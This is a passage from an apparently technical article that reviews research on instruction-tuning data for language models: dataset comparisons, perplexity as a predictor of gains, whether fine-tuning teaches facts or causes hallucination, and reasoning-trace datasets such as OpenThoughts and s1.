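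HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score near 30% has a standard error of up to 3.6 points. FLAN v2's loss of 11.8 points on pass@10 is about 2.6 standard errors, and the 7B model's score also fell, from 20.5 to 12.9. Code-Alpaca's lead over the base model on pass@1 is 1.2 standard errors, but it is more credible because the 7B model gained a similar amount, from 11.0 to 16.6, and again did better with Code-Alpaca than with any other single dataset. On pass@10, the order of Code-Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca reverses between the two model sizes, so neither has a reliable lead.

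MMLU is much more precise, with about 14,000 questions and a standard error of 0.4 points. FLAN v2's gain of 8.3 points there is far larger than chance would explain. GPT4-Alpaca's loss on TyDiQA would be about four standard errors even if that test had only 200 questions.

### How much depends on the base model

Wang and colleagues also compared base models by training four of them, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same mixture of seven of the datasets.

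| Base model | Pretraining tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 32.6 | 13.5 | 27.9 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 34.8 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 32.8 | 20.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 25.0 | 38.5 | 43.5 | 29.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 37.0 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 33.9 |

The four models rank in the same order in every column, and that order follows the amount of pretraining text. They also differ in what text they saw, so the table doesn't prove that quantity was the reason. But the differences are large. LLaMA-2 7B scored 51.2 on TyDiQA before any instruction tuning, well above LLaMA 7B after it. On GSM8K the two base models were only 2 points apart before tuning (10.0 and 12.0) and 12 points apart afterwards. A base model's score before tuning can therefore be a poor guide to its score after tuning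 on the same data.

Larger models gained less from the mixture. It raised LLaMA's MMLU score by 13.3 points at 7B, 7.0 at 13B, 3.1 at 30B and 0.5 at 65B. At 65B, GSM8K still rose by 9 points, but BBH fell by 3.7. The researchers also halved the learning rate and the maximum length for the two largest models, so size was not the only difference. They conclude that instruction tuning doesn't strengthen abilities that are already strong, and that it must be done carefully to avoid damaging them.

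Newer models show the same trend. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares released base models with their tuned versions on GSM8K, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. The base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. The much larger Kimi-K2 scored 97.9% before tuning and 95.8% after. But on the harder Math-500 test, tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2%. Allowing 20 attempts favours base models if their answers are more varied. The tuned versions had also gone through their developers' whole post-training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of instruction data. The GSM8K scores still fit the view that a large base model already has most of the ability the test measures.

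### Ten datasets of equal size on ten base models

A comparison on one base model can't show whether an effect comes from the dataset alone or from its combination with that model. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* with 1,070 training runs, of which 1,059 succeeded. They used twelve base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese, and reported results mainly for ten of them.

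The datasets were Alpaca, LIMA and UltraChat (conversations between two copies of ChatGPT) for general requests; Code-Alpaca and Magicoder for programming; OpenMathInstruct and MathInstruct for mathematics; and three parts of FLAN covering knowledge, reasoning and comprehension. In the main experiment the researchers drew 1,000 examples from each, which removes the differences in size that affect the 2023 comparison. They trained each model for ten passes, both by updating all the weights and by LoRA, which needs less computation and trains a small set of added weights. They then ran twelve tests, mostly without solved examples in the prompt.

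Some effects appeared across the base models. Alpaca and UltraChat generally improved scores. The two mathematics sets helped most on the mathematics tests. Magicoder improved coding and raised scores on a wider range of other tests than the mathematics sets did. Training on English data also raised scores on Chinese and Japanese versions of MMLU.

FLAN lowered most scores. The main exception was Natural Questions, a test of factual recall whose training questions are part of FLAN's knowledge subset. In the 2023 results, FLAN v2 gave the best MMLU score, but the experiments differ. Harada and colleagues used an older version of FLAN without chains of thought, split it into subsets, and trained newer base models on 1,000 examples instead of 100,000. FLAN v2 raises MMLU for LLaMA, but it would be risky to assume the same for a current model.

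LIMA was also disappointing, as its hand-picked examples produced smaller gains than 1,000 random examples from Alpaca or UltraChat. The original case for LIMA was that people preferred its model's answers, but ten of the twelve tests here have answer keys. The result is therefore evidence against using careful selection to raise benchmark scores, but weaker evidence about whether people like the answers.

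Other effects varied with the base model. Some models improved with almost every dataset, while others barely changed. Models from the same family, such as Llama 3 and its Chinese and Japanese descendants, responded similarly, and the main language of pretraining made little difference. Two datasets might help with the same tests in one base model and with different tests in another. The relationships between tests were much more stable across base models, so a dataset that raised one mathematics score usually raised the other.

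Harada and colleagues report that five underlying patterns account for over 90% of the variation in the results, which they take as a sign that the models respond similarly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because twelve tests can produce at most twelve patterns, and three of the tests are versions of MMLU. The figure may mainly reflect overlap between the tests.

Two studies from 2026 repeat parts of this design, each for a single skill. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eleven reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models on each set of solutions. They generated every dataset three times and averaged the results, which reduces noise. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's solutions ranked last for all five base models, while DeepSeek-R1's ranked second for Llama-3.1-8B and seventh for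 Qwen-2.5-7B. Scores again depended heavily on the base model. Trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 solutions, Llama scored 28.1% and Qwen 47.3%.

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) studies models that call software tools. The choice of dataset had about as large an effect as the training method, and the dataset effects were largely consistent across model sizes. Models trained on the Glaive dataset scored 64.8% on a different tool-calling test, while models without this training scored 73.7%. Glaive models likely scored lower because the dataset's examples mostly contain a single call. As with SuperNI in 2023, training on data in a narrow format lowered scores on a related task in another format.

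### Does familiar data cause better results?

Harada and colleagues looked for a property of the data that would predict its benefit. The similarity in meaning between a dataset and a test had almost no predictive value (a correlation of 0.11, which was not statistically significant), and average length had only a little. The best predictor was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

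$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(t_j \mid t_{<j})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and the expression in brackets is the average loss per token. In the earlier "Paris." example, the total loss over three tokens was 1.02, so the average is 0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41. If the dataset had answered "Lyon" and the model had given that token a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would be 5.2. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 4 means it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

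Across many models and tests, datasets with lower perplexity for the base model gave larger gains. Harada and colleagues call this a "law", but the evidence is a correlation among ten datasets that also differ in subject, author and style. Answer length could explain the correlation even if the model's familiarity with the text has no effect. In a one-word answer, the hard-to-predict token is most of the text, whereas a long explanation also contains many predictable words, which lower its perplexity. The very short examples in FLAN's knowledge subset train a model to give abrupt answers, and they might also give the subset high perplexity.

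A stronger test keeps the requests the same and changes only the answers. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected 350,400 requests that each had at least two different answers in the public data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. They trained one copy of a base model on each request's most probable answer according to that model, another on a random answer and a third on the least probable. The averages below cover the four tests with answer keys (BBH, MMLU, competition mathematics and LeetCode programming problems) and leave out two win rates.

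| Base model | Least likely answers | Random answers | Most likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1 | 43.2 | 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2 | 37.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3 | 61.4 | 62.7 |

The order is the same for all three models, which is good evidence that the fit between answer and model has some causal effect. Much of the effect is in mathematics, while MMLU scores hardly changed for Llama and Qwen. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity, because a likelier answer may also be shorter, clearer or more often correct.

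Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, removed that problem by keeping the answers as well. They masked every token with a probability below 40% (a perplexity above 2.5), which excluded 20% to 24% of the tokens. Normal training on Python problems lowered the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B's scores on other tasks by an average of 35% of their original value. With the mask, those scores fell by only 0.2%, and the score on the Python problems rose by 3% instead of falling by 2%. For this model, training on low-probability tokens evidently caused the forgetting. Masking also left the weights closer to their starting values, so part of the benefit may come from changing the model less. The models in the study could already follow instructions, and a base model may need to learn from some low-probability tokens before it can.

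Choosing surprising examples from a large pool also lowers a model's scores compared with choosing at random. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7B averaged 42.2 over seven tests after training on 10,000 random examples drawn evenly from the sources in a pool of 200,000. It averaged 34.2 with the 10,000 most surprising examples (those with the highest perplexity) and 39.4 with examples from the middle of the range. The sets differed in their requests as well as their answers, and Ivison and colleagues didn't test the examples with the lowest perplexity.

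Answers with the lowest perplexity don't always train the best model. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, give cases where the more predictable of two answer styles produced a worse model. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, step-by-step answers had a perplexity of 2.09 and led to 62.7% accuracy, while direct answers from Claude had a perplexity of 1.96 and led to 59.2%. They also found that padding an answer with redundant wording could lower its perplexity, even though the model would rarely write that way itself. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on solutions written by an already tuned copy of the same model, which should be highly familiar text. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 with these solutions and 36.8 with the original ones, a drop they attribute to a loss of variety.

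Yang and colleagues provide the clearest picture of a middle range. These are six of their eleven sets of solutions, with results for Qwen-2.5-7B and perplexities converted from the average loss per token:

| Author of the solutions | Perplexity for the base model | Mathematics score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 1.73 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 1.82 | 48.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 1.92 | 52.0 |
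| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 2.16 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.29 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.90 | 42.7 |

The best solutions fell between the most and least predictable. Yang and colleagues argue that a useful token is one the model wouldn't have chosen but ranked near the top. To measure this, they rank each token among all the possible tokens, add up the ranks over a solution, and divide by the sum of the losses. A low ratio means that the solution's tokens tend to have low probability but still rank near the top. Across the five base models, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value with the final score, stronger than any measure based on probability alone. Plain perplexity is still useful for rejecting data that is very improbable under a base model, but it can't reliably rank the remaining datasets.

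## Can instruction data teach a model facts?

A base model may assign a low probability to an answer because of its wording, or because the answer contains a fact that the model never learned in pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether instruction tuning can teach a model such facts.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that instruction data mostly can't teach a model facts. Under their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. As evidence, they reported that people judged the answers of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on the LIMA dataset at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, but such preferences are weak evidence about what a model knows.

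The opposing view is that tuning can add both knowledge and skill, given enough of the right data. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

### Broad conversations and narrow question-answer pairs

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined whether developers could cheaply copy ChatGPT by training on its output. The researchers' broad dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. Their narrow dataset, NQ-Synthetic, imitated Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. To build it, they took ten question-answer pairs from the test's validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and had it write 6,000 similar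 pairs.

These are the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| NQ-Synthetic | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow set closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger base model and ChatGPT. Training on the broad set widened the gap, although crowd workers rated the resulting models' answers highly.

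NQ-Synthetic probably didn't teach the models many of the facts they were tested on, because few of its 6,000 facts are likely to be in the test. Most of the gain more plausibly comes from learning to state, in the expected form, facts that the base model already stored. As with the TyDiQA scores, longer answers may explain part of the loss from ShareGPT-Mix, because the test counts only exact matches. Gudibande and colleagues describe tuning as a light way of training a model to extract its own knowledge. They found that using a larger base model raised scores much more than adding conversations did.

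Wang and colleagues replied that data from a stronger model can bring large improvements if it covers a wide range of skills and subjects. Their mixture of seven datasets raised LLaMA 13B's GSM8K score from 14.5% to 40.5% and its HumanEval pass@10 from 28.6% to 35.9%. Training on only the four datasets without answers from OpenAI's models gave 38.5% and 25.0%, so the data from those models accounts for the coding gain but little of the mathematics gain.

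The evidence that instruction data teaches a model facts is not conclusive. Wang and colleagues found that training on ShareGPT raised a model's MMLU score by 7 points, while Gudibande and colleagues found no gain from similar data. But Gudibande and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, and these already show a base model how to answer a multiple-choice question. Wang and colleagues put in none, so some of the 7 points may reflect a better grasp of the format.

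### A known and an unknown fact as training targets

To study unfamiliar facts directly, researchers need to know which facts a base model already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, collected 170 answers to each question from Google's base model PaLM 2-S, using ten different sets of solved examples. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and highly known if the model's most likely answer was right with all ten sets. Two of their items show the difference:

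| | Highly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who founded Science of Mind? | Where is Benedict located? |
| Training target | Ernest Holmes | Hubbard County |
| Base model's answers | Ernest Holmes, every time | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas and others |

If the base model gives "Ernest Holmes" a probability of 0.9 and "Hubbard County" a probability of 0.001, the losses are 0.11 and 6.9. Training on the Ernest Holmes example changes little, except that the model becomes more likely to state what it recalls in a few words. The loss on the Benedict example is much larger. Training can reduce it by storing the link between Benedict and Hubbard County, but also by making the model more likely to name some county whenever a question asks where an obscure place is. The second change carries over to other questions, where it leads the model to confidently give made-up answers.

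Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts. The model learned these much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they had become harmful. A linear fit to the results gave

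$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

where $K$ is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer, as a share of the whole training set, and $U$ is the same for unknown facts. With a half-and-half training set, a model that has learned everything has a predicted accuracy of 36.4%. If training stops when it has learned all the known facts and a fifth of the unknown ones, the prediction is 39.7%.

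The model also lost accuracy on highly known facts. When trained only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

Changing the training answers can prevent much of this. When the researchers replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over all the test questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong after ordinary training on the same questions.

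### Does more factual data help?

Fifty passes is far more than most developers use, but a single pass can also do harm. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five Llama models for one pass on short questions about places. They grouped the facts by how often the base model could already complete them, and varied the number of training examples from 60 upwards. When the models answered without reference material, accuracy peaked at 240 examples and tended to fall with more. When trained on facts it had never completed correctly, Llama-3-8B scored 8.9 points lower after 1,920 examples than after 240.

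With 1,920 examples, the results for Llama-3-8B depended heavily on how familiar the training facts were. The overall score is an average of five groups of test facts, from never known to best known:

| How often the base model completed the training facts correctly | Overall accuracy | Best-known test facts | Never-known test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5 | 83.5 | 1.8 |
| Up to 25% | 52.7 | 84.2 | 1.0 |
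| 25–50% | 57.5 | 90.7 | 0.8 |
| 50–75% | 55.2 | 91.7 | 0.6 |
| Over 75% | 53.9 | 93.2 | 0.6 |

Partly known facts made the best training data. Training on more of them also hardly reduced the model's accuracy, which the paper's figures imply was 59.2% after 240 examples and 57.5% after 1,920. The steep decline therefore came mainly from unfamiliar facts. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples on short questions about places, for which a model mostly has to learn the form of the answer, so this peak doesn't show how many examples a general assistant needs.

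Gekhman and colleagues also got their best results from facts that the model sometimes recalled. When tested on such facts, the model scored 69.9% after training on facts of the same kind and 60.1% after training only on highly known facts. Training on weakly remembered facts seems to help the model recall them. This is some evidence against the strictest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the answer format was the same in both cases.

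### Why learning new facts damages old ones

Possible causes of the damage include a readiness to guess and interference, in which storing a new fact disturbs similar facts already in the model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared these explanations by teaching models that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models knew nothing about either kind of place, so training on either should have made them readier to guess in general.

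After training on 10,000 new places, the model's accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 10.3 points when the places had realistic names and by 2.1 when they had codes. After a million places, the drop was 39 points with names and at most 4 with codes.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified memory that links a vector for each subject, its key $k$, to an answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of a possible answer $y$ to an old question by

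$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the vectors for answer $y$ and for the new fact's answer, and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The angle brackets are inner products, and the last one measures how much the two subjects' keys overlap. The keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. If the new subject is a code instead, its key overlaps less with Milan's and the push is smaller.

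The experiment is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A model could learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name but not about codes. Gekhman and colleagues also found that training on unknown facts lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training data, and a general habit of guessing would explain that more easily than interference would.

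If interference is the main cause, developers should be able to add new facts while protecting old ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. It learned 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. They then added a penalty for moving the model's token probabilities away from those of an earlier copy, which they had trained for one pass on known facts alone. With the penalty, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

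### How much does this matter for ordinary instruction data?

Instruction datasets rarely consist of lists of obscure facts, and a typical one does less damage to a model's factual accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same base model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. When they trained it with the penalty, accuracy rose to 85.2%.

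Ordinary instruction data contains many claims that a small model can't recall. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke 3,468 OpenAssistant answers into separate claims and tested whether the base model Qwen3-4B could recall each one. It consistently recalled 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge. Another model then rewrote the answers without the other 21%, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

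The researchers asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The model trained on the original answers refused 4 requests, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of its claims. The model trained on the rewritten answers refused 252, and Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims. It made roughly 7,000 fewer unsupported claims than the first model, but also 2,500 fewer supported ones. A larger dataset didn't solve the problem. When the same base model was trained on Tülu 3, which has about 270 times as many examples, Wikipedia supported 34.4% of its claims.

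Some of this improvement could come from the refusals in the rewritten data. Becker and colleagues therefore built three training sets with the same requests and the same number of refusals, changing only which factual claims the other answers contained. After training on known claims only, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies had support, compared with 39.5% after training on half known and half unknown claims, and 39.1% after training on unknown claims only. The familiarity of the claims therefore matters even when the number of refusals is the same, and mixing in known claims did little to offset the unknown ones. The model trained on known claims only also declined to write 214 of the biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the others, so it was partly avoiding the harder subjects.

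### What each side can still claim

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis have their best evidence in skills. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate it in terms of the shortest program that brings a pretrained model up to a chosen score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

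$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, and $P_\theta$ a program $P$ with access to the model's weights $\theta$. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or added weights, in compressed form. On this view, adaptation is superficial if a short program achieves a high score on a task that would need a very long program without the model. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, the base model Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K, whereas none of the three base models in the study scored above 30% without help. A program that short can't contain a method for solving mathematics problems, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

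*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) had reached a different conclusion because it counted only changes to a model's output layer as superficial. Those changes were enough to make answers safer but left a gap in mathematics and on TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the output layer is a poor choice, since other methods gave shorter programs and higher scores. They concede that the best possible score may take far more information. The hypothesis also fits the results of *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), in which a little instruction tuning taught a 1-billion-parameter model the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

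But a short program can't supply many arbitrary facts. Specifying which of 200 equally likely countries a place is in takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so doing this for a million invented places would take about 955 kilobytes. If those facts aren't in the base model, the training data has to provide them.

Critics of the hypothesis can point out that training data does sometimes provide facts in a usable form. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. A direct question might ask which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question who that artist's father is. They then trained the model on the direct questions and their answers. These are the percentages correct:

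| Starting model | Direct, before | Direct, after | Two-step, before | Two-step, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 65 | 12 | 37 |
| Tuned first on older multi-step questions | 32 | 81 | 27 | 55 |

The direct scores after training mainly measure memorisation, because the model had seen those questions. The two-step questions were new, and the rise from 27% to 55% is about four standard errors, so the model had learned facts it could combine with others. Earlier tuning on older questions also made a large difference, though it included none of the news. Supplying the facts in the prompt worked better than training on them. When the researchers left the events out of training and put the relevant one in the prompt, the model tuned on multi-step questions answered 71% of the two-step questions correctly.

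## Which data improve mathematics, reasoning and coding?

Instruction tuning adds facts slowly, but the right data can quickly raise scores in mathematics and coding. In the 2023 comparison of twelve datasets, CoT, whose answers include reasoning steps written by people, produced the largest gain on GSM8K. Most later work on reasoning data extends that idea with longer solutions written by models.

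### Why worked steps help

Take an invented problem: "A shop sells pens in boxes of 12. Mia buys 3 boxes, gives away 8 pens and shares the rest equally among 4 friends. How many pens does each friend get?" A dataset could contain either of these answers:

| Style | Training answer |
|---|---|
| Direct | 7 |
| With steps | Three boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36 pens. After giving away 8, Mia has 36 − 8 = 28. Each friend gets 28 ÷ 4 = 7. |

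In the direct answer, 7 is the only number that counts towards the loss. To predict it, the model has to multiply, subtract and divide before it writes anything. If it gives 9 a higher probability instead, the loss is equally high whichever calculation went wrong.

In the longer answer, each intermediate result has its own term in the loss. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 to 36, 28 and 7. The losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.11, so most of the training signal from these numbers concerns the subtraction, where the model is weakest. Each calculation is also easier because the previous result is already in the text. To predict 28, the model only has to subtract 8 from 36.

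When a model is in use, the steps it has already written help it in the same way, but it now produces the intermediate results itself, so an early mistake can spoil later steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve 73% of three-step problems and 35% of ten-step problems, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested their 13-billion-parameter models on GSM8K with prompts whose solved examples either gave only the answers or included the steps.

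| Training data | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0 | 14.5 |
| CoT | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| ShareGPT | 6.0 | 27.0 |
| Seven datasets, including CoT | 4.5 | 40.5 |

Training on CoT helped far more when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The 5.5-point gain on direct answers is a little under two standard errors and could be due to chance. The mixture of seven datasets gave the best score when the model wrote out its steps, but did slightly worse than the base model when it answered directly. The models seem to have learned to calculate in writing, with little of that skill carrying over to direct answers. These results fit the explanation above, although they can't separate the benefit of training on each step from the benefit of having earlier steps to read.

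### Choosing questions and teachers for long traces

The human-written answers in CoT are short and contain only the successful steps. A trace from a reasoning model can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and corrections. A model trained on such traces can learn to recover from its own mistakes, which matters more as problems get longer.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices matter in building a set of traces. For each option, they produced 31,600 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, on them. They averaged its scores over eight tests of mathematics, coding and science, kept the best or most scalable option, and moved on to the next choice. The table shows some of the results. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the rows use different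 subjects and stages.

| Choice | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Source of coding questions | Best source 38.8, worst source 21.6 |
| Number of coding sources combined | One 39.9, two 41.3, four 38.6, sixteen 36.4 |
| Answers per science question | One 35.0, four 35.8, sixteen 36.2 |
| Selection of mathematics answers | Random 41.6, approved by a GPT model 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B 44.2, DeepSeek-R1 41.6, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 30.6 |

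The source of the questions made one of the largest differences. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers for every source, so the 17-point gap between coding sources comes from the questions. Part of the gap may reflect quantity, since the researchers repeated questions from small sources to reach 31,600. Whether people or models had written the questions mattered much less. The best model-written set of mathematics questions led to an average of 58.8 on the mathematics tests, and the best human-written set led to 58.5.

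Questions in one subject could sometimes replace questions in another. Training on the best mathematics questions gave a science score of 45.6, about the same as training on the best science questions (45.3). But it gave a score of only 12.4 on the coding tests, compared with 27.5 for the best coding questions.

Hard questions were more useful than randomly chosen ones. For coding, the researchers had a model rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions to which a model wrote the longest answers. Compared with random selection, these methods raised the average score by about 6 points for coding and 4 for mathematics.

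Combining many sources lowered scores. Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than diversity, but they added sources in order of rank, so each larger combination also contained weaker questions. A fairer test of diversity would combine sources of equal quality.

The results for repeated answers are better evidence that a dataset of this size doesn't need many different questions. About 2,000 questions with sixteen answers each make up the 31,600 examples, and the model trained on them did as well as with one answer to each of many more questions. When good questions are scarce, developers can therefore enlarge a dataset cheaply by collecting several answers to each one.

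Checking the answers didn't help. For this test, the researchers generated twice as many answers as they needed and kept half. Keeping mathematics answers that a GPT model had approved gave a lower average than keeping a random half, and no filter in any subject clearly improved on training with all the answers. One possible reason is that teachers make more mistakes on hard questions, so a filter for correctness removes many of the most useful questions. A wrong solution can also contain many correct steps.

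A better reasoning model was not always a better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, and by 23 on another science test, yet the student trained on QwQ-32B's traces did better. The student and QwQ-32B both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so QwQ-32B's text may have been more familiar to the student. The ranking of teachers might differ for other students, as it did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus came last in both studies.

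The final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in coding and 100,000 in science. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 53.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The researchers hadn't used this test to choose between dataset options, so selection alone doesn't explain the result. But the two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5, which may account for part of the gap.

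### Are a thousand examples enough?

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to get strong reasoning from as little data as possible. They collected 59,000 questions and used one of Google's Gemini reasoning models to write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples, then every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve. From the rest, they repeatedly picked one of 50 subjects at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000.

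They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, and compared it with copies trained on other selections from the same pool:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly across subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
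| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, compared with 500 in MATH500 and 198 in GPQA Diamond, so one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The model trained on the selected 1,000 examples solved 15 of the 30, and the model trained on the full set solved 16. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 in favour of the large one, so the results don't show that the two sets are equally good. However, they do show that 1,000 traces can greatly improve a model that has already had other post-training, and that the choice of examples matters for hard problems. The selected set's advantage was clearest when compared with the evenly spread set, with an interval of 10 to 40 points on AIME.

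Muennighoff and colleagues used a model to grade the selected traces, and it marked only 53.6% of the answers as correct. They deliberately kept the traces with wrong answers because they wanted the model they were training to learn how to reason, not particular solutions. They suggest that the model had already learned to reason during pretraining and that the traces activated this ability, an explanation close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

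Part of the headline result for *s1* comes from a change in how the model is run. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software can replace it with the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its answer. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% without further training.

*LIMO* (2025) also relies on a small set of difficult problems, about 1,000 according to Guha and colleagues. When they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on several public datasets, OpenThoughts3 outperformed *LIMO* and a later version of the *s1* data. Scores in their experiments also kept rising as they increased the data from 316 to 31,600 examples. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A thousand good traces can produce a useful reasoning model cheaply, but much larger sets have produced better ones.

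### Does the student need the whole trace?

Long traces are expensive to train on and often repetitive. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, tested whether a model learns as much from part of one. They split traces into steps at the blank lines and cut out the middle, removing about 20% of all the tokens in the dataset. For comparison, they also trained models on only the beginnings or only the ends. These are averages over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and a set of competition mathematics problems:

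| Starting model and data | Whole trace | Beginning and end | Beginning only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 1,000 traces from *s1* | 73.5 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100,000 from OpenThoughts3 | 65.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
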